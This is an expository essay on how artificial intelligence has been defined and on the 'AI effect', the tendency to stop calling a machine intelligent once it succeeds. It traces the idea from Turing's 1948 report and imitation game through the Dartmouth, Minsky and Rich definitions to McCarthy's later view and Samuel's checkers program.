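# Defining artificial intelligence by human performance, and the AI effect

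## What the definitions say and what the AI effect is

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) refers to both a field of research and the machines and programs it produces. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. One old definition counts a machine as AI if it does something that would require intelligence in a human. Others depend on the machine's methods, or on whether it senses its surroundings, makes a choice and acts. Once machines can do something reliably, people tend to stop calling it AI or to stop thinking it requires intelligence. Researchers have complained about this for so long that it has its own name, the AI effect.

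### Three kinds of definition

Under a *human-comparative definition*, a machine counts as AI if it does something that would require intelligence in a person. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, gave the best-known version in the late 1960s, when he described AI as the science of getting machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, lists Minsky's definition with nearly identical ones by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1990 and the legal scholar Matthew Scherer in 2016.

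Under a *technique-based definition*, a system counts as AI if its makers built it with one of a list of methods. *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to extend human intellect, gives one such definition, calling AI "a set of methods employed in the AI research program". The methods it lists include machine learning (in which a program derives its behaviour from data), search, logic programming, expert systems and optimization. This definition is somewhat circular, because the methods qualify by being the ones AI researchers use.

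Under a *sense-decide-act definition*, a system counts as AI if it takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve a goal. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call AI "the study of agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". An agent is anything that acts, and a percept is anything the agent senses from its environment. They add the goal with their idea of a rational agent, which takes the action it can expect to work out best.

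Russell and Norvig also use another scheme, found often in the literature, that sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour and whether they compare the machine with people or with an ideal of rationality. Human-comparative definitions fill the human half of the resulting grid, and sense-decide-act definitions mostly belong under ideal behaviour. A bare list of techniques has no natural place in the grid because it sets no standard of performance.

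### Four systems, three verdicts

This section uses four examples: a pocket calculator, a basic wall thermostat that switches the heating on below a set temperature, a word processor's spell checker, and a current chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce new text.

| System | Human-comparative | Technique-based | Sense-decide-act |
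|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Yes | No | Yes, if pressing keys counts as input from the surroundings |
| Thermostat | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Spell checker | Yes | Depends on how it works inside | Yes, if typed words count |
| Current chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes, if typed words count |

A calculator passes the human-comparative test because a person needs intelligence to do long division. Most people find that result absurd, but it follows from the wording. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a lecture paper by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, points out that Minsky's definition concerns what the *task* would require of a human, and that a machine may do the task by other means, without being intelligent. The panel behind *Defining AI*, part of the long-running Stanford study AI100, also considered the calculator. It placed calculators, thermostats and human brains on a single spectrum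 of intelligence with several dimensions, and said that a calculator and a brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but it gives no cut-off for deciding which devices to call AI.

The thermostat does badly in the same column, since someone hired to watch a thermometer and work a switch would need patience and perhaps not much else. That verdict depends on how much intelligence one thinks the job takes, and Schuett objects to definitions that compare machines with humans because people dispute what human intelligence is. The spell checker and the chatbot are easier to judge, because proofreading, answering questions and drafting letters all take a literate person.

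Definitions that require success also exclude systems that fail. A self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians fails at what a competent driver does. Schuett notes, following Scherer, that such a definition would exclude this car even though its failure is what makes it dangerous.

In the technique column, neither the calculator nor the thermostat counts as AI. Engineers fixed the calculator's procedures in advance, and the thermostat only compares two temperatures, though one that learns a household's habits could count. A spell checker is ordinary software if it looks each word up in a stored dictionary and AI if it relies on a model that learned from millions of sentences, even though the user sees the same red underline in both cases.

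A chatbot built on a language model counts as AI under any list of techniques that includes machine learning. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give language models that learn to predict the next piece of text as an example of machine learning. However, such lists can exclude systems that almost everyone expects them to include. The same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but exclude from the definition a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules.

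The definition in the sense-decide-act column is the most permissive. A thermostat meets it easily because it senses the temperature, "decides" and acts on the room in service of a goal. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs, airplanes and countries. The other three systems also meet the definition, but only if the idea of surroundings is stretched. *Agents and Environments*, a chapter in the book's 2023 edition, does this by counting typed words as stimuli and displaying information as an action.

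The definition could be tightened in at least two ways, which give opposite answers for a thermostat and a chatbot. Requiring physical sensors and a physical effect would keep the thermostat but exclude a chatbot that only exchanges text. The other way is to require that the decisions be hard, which Russell and Norvig lean towards. Their chapter *Intelligent Agents* concedes that a hand-held calculator could be viewed as an agent that chooses to display "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", but they think this analysis explains very little. In a fuller passage from the 2022 edition, quoted on I2AI's university course page *Environments & Agents*, they place AI at the end of the spectrum where the machine has substantial computing resources and its decisions are not trivial. That reading would include the chatbot and exclude the thermostat. But someone still has to judge which decisions are trivial,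 and it is hard to see how they could do so without considering how hard the decision would be for a person.

None of this seems to trouble people who work in the field very much, and the AI100 panel even suspects that the lack of a precise definition has helped AI to grow. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) showed 98 AI researchers six technologies, gave them no definition, and asked whether each was based on AI. For Apple's voice assistant Siri, 93% agreed at least somewhat, and for binoculars nobody did. Five of the six items drew fairly clear majorities. The exception was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, at 60%. That is strange if researchers have a sense-decide-act definition in mind, because a vacuum cleaner that detects dirt and moves between two squares is one of Russell and Norvig's own illustrations of an agent. The respondents came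 from mailing lists and were not a random sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the Roomba still came out well behind Siri.

### The AI effect and its two forms

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling something "AI", or to stop regarding it as intelligent, once machines have learned to do it. These are two different changes, and writers who use the term often mean only one of them.

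The AI100 panel describes a technology that enters common use, grows familiar and "stops being considered AI", while newer technology takes its place. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Both describe *loss of the name*, a change in what people call a technology. One can check for it in product descriptions, textbooks and everyday speech.

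In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo describes a different process, in which a task drops off the list of AI problems once a machine has solved it "without full-fledged intelligence". People conclude from the machine's success that the task did not require intelligence after all, or at least that this machine showed none. This *denial of intelligence* is a judgement about the machine, and a survey of vocabulary cannot settle whether it is right.

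The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Chatbots are an obvious current example of denial without loss of the name. Companies sell them as AI, and nearly everyone, including critics, calls them that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the researcher Melanie Mitchell's view that phrases such as "AI thinks" mislead the public and even scientists. Instead of saying that an AI system knows the answer, one might say that the AI system's output contains it, which removes the claim of knowledge but keeps the term "AI". The same work describes researchers who would class large models as cultural and social technologies. On their view, a model makes human-generated information accessible, as a library does, and also reorganizes it on a large scale, as markets and bureaucracies do.

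A related complaint concerns the word "reasoning". In the research that popularized chain-of-thought prompting, it refers to the intermediate text a model produces before its final answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that this usage presents wordy output as evidence of a mental process, but lets researchers fall back on the purely operational meaning when challenged. One can accept this criticism of the word and still be undecided about whether the system is intelligent.

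The AI effect is a withdrawal, so it requires a change in what someone accepts as a sign of intelligence. A critic who never thought that fluent writing proved intelligence, and who says so again when a chatbot writes fluently, has withdrawn nothing. The term applies only to people who would once have accepted the performance as a sign of intelligence, or to a community whose accepted tests have changed. In much loose discussion of the AI effect, people combine one group's earlier opinions with another group's later ones, as if the same group had changed its mind.

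The spell checker is the opposite case. People can stop calling it "AI" in everyday speech without disputing what it does, because everyone agrees that it finds misspelt words. Automated licence plate readers, cameras that pick out vehicle registration numbers, are a similar example. In the survey by Krafft and colleagues, 80% of the researchers agreed that these are AI. Government employees in an earlier study of city technology policy did not class them as AI or machine learning, although the readers depend on optical character recognition, the conversion of images of letters into text. The disagreement is not about whether the cameras can read a number plate. The employees may never have called these cameras AI, so the example does not show that the cameras lost the name, only that one group can withhold it while another uses it.

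Schuett defends written definitions of AI on the grounds that they are harder to change than everyday usage. On this view, McCarthy's remark applies to what people generally consider to be AI, and does not by itself count against any specific definition. That seems right for a fixed list of techniques. It is less clearly right for Minsky's definition, because readers can change their minds about what requires intelligence even if the wording stays the same for fifty years.

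### What depends on the boundary

The boundary has its most immediate consequences in law. The European Commission's guidelines stress that the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that meet its definition of an AI system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) deliberately avoids the term "AI" in its main definition. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", which covers computation that processes personal data and helps someone reach a decision about an individual. Read literally, this could cover a loan officer's calculator, so the bill excludes calculators by name, along with spell-checking. It also excludes chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions, such as those on jobs or loans, and a usage policy forbids using their output that way. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by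 Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the company x.AI delays it.

Krafft and colleagues worried that lawmakers were using the wrong kind of definition. In the policy documents they read, 57% of the definitions emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour, whereas about two-thirds of the researchers in their second survey preferred definitions based on ideal or rational performance. They argued that definitions based on human likeness best suit hypothetical future machines and could draw attention away from systems already in use. This argument works against definitions that require something like a human mind, but less well against Minsky's, which covers existing systems such as licence plate readers and calculators. Current chatbots have weakened the argument further.

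Where the boundary of AI is drawn also affects how much progress the field appears to have made. People who count only the tools still called AI will underrate what AI research has produced, because they leave out tools that have lost the name. But Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says in Marketplace's *Not all AI is, well, AI* (2025) that some of what companies sell as AI is century-old statistics and simple formulas under a new label. Counting those products as recent advances would overstate the field's progress.

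The same vagueness can cost money in a contract. If one company's rights end when another builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth and ability, both sides need to know what counts as building it, but that term has no agreed definition either.

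## Human performance as the measure, from Turing to McCarthy, 1948 to 2007

Before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, people were already measuring machines against human performance and complaining that the measure shifted. The comparison and the complaint both appear in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report by the mathematician Alan Turing for Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

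Turing titled the report's last section "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He argued that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. We are not much tempted to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. Two people may therefore disagree about the same object because one has "found out the rules of its behaviour".

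Turing then described an experiment using a program that played tolerable chess. Hardly anyone in 1948 had access to a programmable computer, so he used a "paper machine", meaning a person who carries out a written program by hand with pencil and paper. In the experiment, A and C are rather poor chess players, while B, who works the paper machine, should be both a mathematician and a chess player so that the moves don't take too long. C plays against either A or the paper machine in another room, with moves passed between the rooms. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he was playing. Turing had tried a less tidy version himself. Elsewhere in the report he said that someone who plays such a machine gets a definite feeling of being up against "something alive".

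The experiment happens to include both of Turing's observers. C sees only the moves and may sense a mind behind them, while B has to work through the rules for every move and is unlikely to see any intelligence in them.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* that writers on Turing almost always overlook these paragraphs. The paragraphs come very close to stating the AI effect, seven years before the field had a name. Turing's observers disagree with each other at a single moment, whereas the AI effect requires somebody to change their mind. However, C may well come to share B's opinion after reading the program. Turing's observers also withdraw credit for intelligence because they know how the machine succeeded, whereas in most later accounts people withdraw it because the machine has succeeded. This made little practical difference in 1948, when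 a machine could play chess only if somebody had first written out the rules for it. It makes a large difference for a machine that succeeds by methods nobody can follow, because Turing's remark gives no reason to expect people to withdraw credit from that machine.

*Deceptive Appearances* (Wheeler, 2020) recounts that Turing also thought some people rejected the idea of machine intelligence because they would not admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals, or because they found the attempt to build such machines irreverent. He called these objections "purely emotional" and said they did not need refuting, though nobody could ignore them completely, because the idea of intelligence was itself emotional. His report therefore contains two explanations for the denial of intelligence. Wounded pride would make a person deny it whatever they knew about the machine, but knowing the rules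 could lead even someone with no pride at stake to deny it.

### The imitation game

Two years later Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaced it. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, one could settle it with a Gallup poll, which was absurd. He proposed the imitation game instead:

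1. An interrogator sits alone and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knowing them only as X and Y. The interrogator has to say which of them is the man.
2. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer and may lie. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth.
3. A computer takes over the man's part, and a human being plays opposite it. The interrogator now has to tell the machine from the person, and can raise almost any subject.
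4. The experimenter compares the two versions. The machine does well if interrogators go wrong about it at least as often as they went wrong about the man.

Turing's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the computer should pretend to be a woman. Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's writings, thinks this unlikely. In his 2004 introduction to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he points out that a later passage of the paper has a man as the truthful player, and that in 1952 Turing described the machine as pretending to be a man.

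In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks a player to add 34957 to 70764. The player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. A pocket calculator counts as AI under Minsky's definition because it does arithmetic, but it would lose the imitation game because it does arithmetic too well.

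Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still lose the game because it was very unlike a person. He called this objection a very strong one, but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody builds a machine that plays the game well. Success in the game is therefore meant to be enough for thinking, but a machine that fails may still be able to think.

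He also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast, not a pass mark, because the machine is scored by comparison with the man and the woman. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, also by Proudfoot, adds that Turing said on the radio in 1952 that it would take "at least 100 years" for a machine to stand a chance with no questions barred.

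Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is the reverse of the AI effect, because people would be extending a word to machines instead of withdrawing it. It is also hard to reconcile with his 1948 remark, though his interest in machines that learn might explain how he could hold both views. Turing observes in the 1950 paper that the teacher of a learning machine will often have little idea what is going on inside it. If nobody has found out the machine's rules, people should still be tempted to see it as intelligent. Turing does not make this connection himself.

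Much of Turing's paper answers objections. In those he called "arguments from various disabilities", critics grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He remarked that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things does little good, because the method must be mechanical and people therefore think it "really rather base". Any explanation of how the machine works then counts against it, which makes it hard to defend.

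Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything, runs into the same difficulty. Turing said that machines often surprised him. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and reflected "no credit on the machine". He suspected that this answer rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians. They assume that whoever knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, and conclude that merely working them out is no achievement.

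But some of these critics kept to the same standard. Turing thought that the arguments from disabilities were often disguised arguments about consciousness, and he quoted the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who in 1949 had demanded that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". If a machine wrote a good sonnet without feeling anything, Jefferson could consistently deny that it thinks. Turing objected that the demand was impossible to check, which is a different complaint from saying that Jefferson changed his standard.

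### The 1952 broadcast

*Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952) was a discussion on the BBC's Third Programme in January 1952. Turing spoke with Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and Max Newman, a mathematician who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking. When asked to define thinking, Turing declined. He said that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head, and he did not see why they needed to agree on a definition. He thought it was more important to separate the properties of a brain that were worth discussing from those that were not, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge. He suggested calling machines that passed his test "Grade A", to avoid assuming that they thought.

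Turing also said that people concede a machine could do all these things, but then add "but I wouldn't call it thinking". Once someone can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, he said, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work". He suggested that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". Building a thinking machine would then mean making one that did interesting things without our quite knowing how.

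A definition like that would produce the AI effect automatically, because a mental process would stop counting as thinking once somebody explained it. The definition would also apply to people. If scientists fully explained the brain, it would follow that nobody had ever thought, or at least that people stopped thinking when the explanation was finished. That is a good reason to reject the definition, though people may still have the habit it describes.

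### What the imitation game is meant to show

Turing never explicitly justified replacing a question about thinking with one about a guessing game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three justifications that commentators have offered. Thinking may be nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, success in the game may be evidence of something beyond that behavior, or a machine may think if the people playing the game react to it as a thinker. These answers matter for the AI effect because each leads to a different judgment of someone who admires a machine but stops after seeing how it works.

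Most commentators have interpreted Turing's test as behaviourist. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) cites Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who called the test an operational definition of thinking. On this reading, nothing inside the machine is relevant to whether it thinks, so a person who changes their mind about that after looking inside has made a mistake.

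Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published a well-known objection to Turing's test in 1956. A typed conversation of limited length can go only finitely many ways, so a machine could in principle store an enormous table with a suitable reply for every point in every possible conversation. It would pass the test by only looking up its next line, but hardly anyone would say that it thinks.

Copeland replies that the table would defeat a definition, but that Turing never offered one. A definition has to hold in every possible world, as "unmarried man" does for "bachelor". Turing spoke only of a "criterion", which can be good if it works in the actual world, where nobody could build the table. Newman made a similar point about chess in the broadcast. He said that a routine to analyse every possible variation of the game would take an hour or two to write and "thousands of millions of years" to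 run. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty. Copeland also argues that winning cannot be part of what "thinking" means, because Turing admitted in the 1950 paper that a machine might think and still lose. Similarly, breathing unaided shows that someone is alive, although a person can be alive without it.

Copeland's reply saves the test, but the imaginary lookup table is still a problem for anyone who thinks that looking inside a machine is always unfair. A person who chatted with the table machine for an hour and credited it with intelligence would rightly withdraw that credit after learning how it worked. Learning a machine's rules can therefore be a good reason to change one's mind, at least when the rules amount to looking up the answer.

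Proudfoot also argues against the behaviourist reading from the design of the game. Someone who wanted to test a machine's behaviour would give it a series of tasks. Turing instead tested an interrogator, who might be gullible, and added deception and a human rival. This is a fair point, but a behaviourist could answer that the human player provides a standard of comparison, since nobody has a list of tasks that covers everything people can talk about.

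The philosopher James Moor developed the evidential answer from 1976 onwards. He argued that we believe other people think because this is part of our best explanation of what they do, and that we could come to believe it of a computer in the same way. A machine that passed a rigorous test would give us good inductive grounds for attributing thought to it, but that conclusion would be open to revision. Poor performance in later games could outweigh an early success, and discovering that the machine used a look-up table would overturn the conclusion. On Moor's reading, it is therefore ordinary good practice to change one's mind after looking inside the machine, provided that what one finds is relevant.

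Proudfoot objects that this makes intelligence merely whatever success in the game indicates, although Turing had views about the nature of intelligence as well as the evidence for it. In the broadcast, Newman said that, as he understood the test, one was "not allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Proudfoot says that Turing agreed. Wheeler says, more cautiously, that Turing did not object. According to IEEE Spectrum, the speakers were reading prepared remarks, and Turing had made more changes to the original script than anyone else, so his silence may be some evidence that he agreed. But a rule against looking inside during the test does not forbid looking afterwards.

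Proudfoot treats intelligence as a *response-dependent concept*, one whose correct use depends partly on how observers react. Some philosophers take this view of colour, holding that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. Proudfoot argues that "emotional concept" was Turing's name for the same idea. On this reading, his criterion is roughly that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

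The word "if" in this definition, without "only if", leaves room for machines that think but lose the game. "In the actual world" excludes the gigantic look-up table. "Unrestricted" means that the conversation can be about almost anything, whereas the 1948 version covered only chess. "Average" reflects Turing's statement in 1952 that the interrogator should not be "an expert about machines". On this reading, the reaction of someone who has found out the machine's rules is real but does not count, like a judgement of colour made under a green lamp.

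Scholars disagree about what Turing meant by calling intelligence an "emotional" concept. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, a doctoral thesis on the imitation game, takes the word in a negative sense and argues that Turing used it to block a bias towards the conservative view that machines can never think. Peter Millican likewise reads Turing as warning against prejudice. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, quotes Gonçalves's thesis at length and replies that Turing applied the word to at least three things: the concept of intelligence, objections that no argument could overcome, and the "pain" and "pleasure" signals by which he proposed to train a machine. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing considered only the objections irrational.

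Gonçalves also thinks that a concept which depends on observers is "mathematically empty" and would have been useless to Turing, who wanted to build an intelligent machine. On this view, engineers working to such a standard would do best to build a machine that deceives, and mechanical parrots would win. Proudfoot replies that builders need to know when they have succeeded, and that the game lets them find out. The game also guards against the human tendency to see minds everywhere. In the early Loebner contests, annual competitions based on the test, interrogators were so anxious not to mistake a machine for a person that they preferred to risk the opposite mistake. Proudfoot also sees no reason to think that a parrot, a program stocked with canned remarks, would do better than any other program. That was a reasonable answer to the chatbots of the Loebner contests, but it is less reassuring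 now that language models have passed versions of the game, because people disagree about whether those models are parrots.

Shlomo Danziger shares the view that intelligence depends on observers, but puts society in the place of the interrogator. In Danziger's account, a machine is intelligent if society sees it as potentially intelligent. Winning the imitation game does not make a machine intelligent, although wins might eventually change how people see machines. This account fits Turing's prediction about usage very well, but Proudfoot points out that it fits badly with Turing's contempt for using a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. Proudfoot also argues that Turing could hardly have designed the game to win people over when he expected them to say "but I wouldn't call it thinking". This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Turing also expected such resistance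 to have faded by the year 2000.

Wheeler accepts that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent but disputes what kind of response-dependence it was. Redness may consist only in looking red to the right observers, which Wheeler calls the *transparency* model. People first picked out water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but those reactions only pointed to an underlying substance, and whether something is water depends on whether it is H₂O. Wheeler calls this the *reference-fixing* model and argues that Turing's view of intelligence fits it. On this reading, we provisionally count the machine as intelligent because of the interrogator's reaction, presuming that the machine has the right kind of inner computation. If it turns out not to, we can withdraw the verdict, as a prospector does with fool's gold.

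Wheeler gives two main reasons for preferring this model. The first is that Turing plainly thought an AI expert who denies that a machine is intelligent because they know how it works could be mistaken. On the transparency model, the expert's only mistake is disagreeing with an average person, which is an odd sort of mistake. The second is the threat of circularity. We can explain redness by appeal to sensations of red without assuming that anything is red, but judging that something is intelligent itself takes intelligence.

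Wheeler's version is the more sensible guide to the AI effect. Someone who looks inside a machine and changes their mind may be right or wrong, depending on whether the rules they found are the kind that make for intelligence. But nobody has discovered what intelligence consists of, as water consists of H₂O, so it is often impossible to tell which. It is also hard to find the idea of such an underlying nature in Turing's own words. Wheeler can point to Turing's statement that intelligence depends partly on "the properties of the object under consideration", but Turing never said that those properties ultimately decide whether something is intelligent.

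### Three definitions compared

McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon gave the field its name in August 1955, in a proposal for a summer of research at Dartmouth College. They defined the problem, "for the present purpose", as making a machine behave in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". They kept Turing's comparison with people but dropped his game's interrogator, rival player and deception.

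The word "called" in the Dartmouth wording brings back something like the Gallup poll, because it makes the answer depend on how people talk. But it depends on how they would talk about a human, so prejudice against machines and knowledge of how the machine works do not affect the judgement. Someone who refuses to call a chess program intelligent can still agree that a person who found the same moves would deserve the word. If people apply the wording strictly, a machine's success gives them no reason to change what counts as intelligent.

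The same proposal rested on the conjecture that researchers could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. If Turing was right that people stop seeing intelligence in behaviour once they find out its rules, this approach was likely to disappoint, because writing such a description means finding out the rules.

Minsky's version, published in 1968 in the collection *Semantic Information Processing*, has "require" where the Dartmouth proposal has "called". This replaces a question about how people use the word "intelligent" with a question about what people need in order to do a task. In her textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Elaine Rich instead defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things "at which, at the moment, people are better".

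| Definition | What counts | Arithmetic by calculator | Chess, once a program beats everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, 1955 | Behaviour that people would call intelligent in a human | Probably | Yes |
| Minsky, 1968 | Tasks for which a person needs intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Rich, 1983 | Tasks at which people are still better | No | No |

A little notation helps show the difference between Minsky and Rich. Let M be the set of tasks for which a person needs intelligence. Whether a task belongs to M depends only on people, not on what machines can do or on the date. Long division was in M before anyone built a calculator and still is.

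People can still change their opinion about what belongs in M. Turing describes the human "computers" of his day, clerks who followed fixed rules and had no authority to depart from them. One might decide that such a clerk needs patience more than intelligence, and remove routine arithmetic from M. The reason would be a discovery about clerks, which one could have made without seeing a calculator. But a successful machine often prompts people to look again at how humans do the task, which is perhaps why the two kinds of reason are so easy to confuse.

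Let R(*t*) be the set of tasks at which people are better than computers at time *t*. Suppose people are better than computers at reading handwritten addresses in one year, but computers are better some years later. The task has then left R, so work on it has stopped being AI. This follows from the words "at the moment" and the machine's success, and doesn't require anyone to be proud, forgetful or unfair. A task could return to R if people later learned to outperform the machines again.

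This argument shows only that the name "AI" no longer applies. Rich's definition does not mention intelligence, so one can accept it and still believe that a world-beating chess program plays with great intelligence. Denying that the program is intelligent requires a further premise, such as the definition of thinking that Turing considered on the radio. The tasks covered by Turing's definition also change over time, but a task drops out when somebody explains how it is done, whether or not a machine does it well. If a chess program beat everyone by methods nobody understood, chess would no longer count as AI under Rich's definition but would still be among Turing's "mental processes that we don't understand".

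Rich was defining a field of study, and her definition is quite sensible as a description of what researchers work on, because they tend to leave solved problems alone. It works badly as a test for products, because it would class a weak chess program as AI and an unbeatable one as ordinary software. Rich's textbook acknowledges that the definition will become outdated, because it refers to the current state of computer science, and that it leaves out problems that neither people nor computers can yet solve well. It would exclude an attempt to prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove. The definition also doesn't specify which people to compare computers with, which mattered in 1983, when chess programs could beat most people who played the game but lost to grandmasters.

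Rich's wording cannot explain the AI effect in general, since Turing had already described people's reluctance to call machines intelligent in 1948 and 1952. Her textbook probably recorded a habit that researchers already had. But anyone who adopts the definition has to stop calling a task AI once machines do it better than people, and so cannot consistently accuse others of bias for doing the same.

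### McCarthy's later view

By 2007 McCarthy, who had helped to write the human comparison into the Dartmouth proposal, wanted to define intelligence without it. That year he revised *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for the general reader. In it he described AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and wrote that the field need not confine itself to methods found in living things. One question is whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on relating it to human intelligence. McCarthy answered "Not yet", explaining that we cannot yet say in general "what kinds of computational procedures we want to call intelligent".

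He gave an example of how human measures of intelligence mislead. A child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with other intellectual abilities, so it is useful in an intelligence test for children. But even a very limited computer can do this easily, so its success is almost no evidence of intelligence.

McCarthy now described the imitation game as a one-sided test. He wrote that we should certainly consider a machine intelligent if it passes, but that a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. Turing had conceded the second point in 1950. The first is more generous to the test than McCarthy and Shannon had been in 1956, when they objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up its answers in a table. Perhaps McCarthy had stopped worrying about this because nobody could build such a table.

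McCarthy's view of method was nearly the opposite of the one Turing had attributed to the public. He held that intelligence involves many mechanisms, only some of which researchers understand. If a task needs only those mechanisms, programs can do it very impressively, and he thought we should consider such programs "somewhat intelligent". On this view, understanding how a program works doesn't make it any less intelligent. McCarthy did think that method mattered, because when a computer needs a huge amount of computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand how to do the task efficiently. But he took this as a sign of how much research remained, not as evidence that the task had never required intelligence.

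In an oral history interview, McCarthy said more bluntly that an ability counts whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism has it. This removes the human from the definition in principle but leaves open which abilities count, a question McCarthy still answered with "Not yet".

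## Early successes dismissed and the name avoided, 1956 to 2006

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, programmers began writing programs that did well at things people find difficult. One of the best known played checkers, and another solved calculus problems. Critics dismissed the checkers program while it was still fairly weak. People stopped considering calculus problems part of AI after others had found much better methods for solving them.

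### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on machine learning in his spare time and demonstrated his checkers program on American television in 1956. He explained the program in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He wanted a computer to behave in a way that, in people or animals, "would be described as involving the process of learning". This definition of learning by comparison with humans closely resembles the Dartmouth definition of intelligence.

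The program chose a move in three steps:

1. It generated every legal move, every reply and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further ahead if a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little.
2. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum, S = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … Each *x* measured some feature of the board, such as the advantage in pieces or the freedom to move, and each *w* set how much that feature counted.
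3. It worked backwards from those scores, assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. This procedure is called minimax.

Samuel added two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores it had calculated for them. If a later search reached a stored position three moves ahead, that position's score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. At first it could reach a winning position and then delay the win, because every path still led to one. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move it lay in the future, so that quick wins scored higher than slow ones. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a "rather better-than-average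 novice".

The other kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its own after each move by comparing the score it had given the board a move earlier with a score found by searching ahead from the current position. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so features that had counted in Alpha's favour gained weight. Alpha also replaced features that proved useless with others from a reserve list of 22. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. After Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero, in case it had got stuck on a poor solution. Samuel reported that in eight to ten hours a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote the program.

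Samuel expected people to doubt this, and recommended games as a demonstration "for those who do not believe that machines can learn". But he did not believe that machines could think. In January 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote that Samuel was perhaps the only leading researcher in this line of work to have taken a strong position against the idea. Samuel argued that a reliable computer does only what its instructions tell it to do. Minsky replied that the programmer may still not know what the instructions will produce, just as a mathematician does not know all the consequences of a set of axioms, so the programmer cannot claim all the credit. Turing had answered Lovelace in much the same way. Minsky's reply is a good one, particularly when the program can beat its author. But Samuel's view shows that some of the people who denied machines intelligence worked in the field and had reasons other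 than wounded pride.

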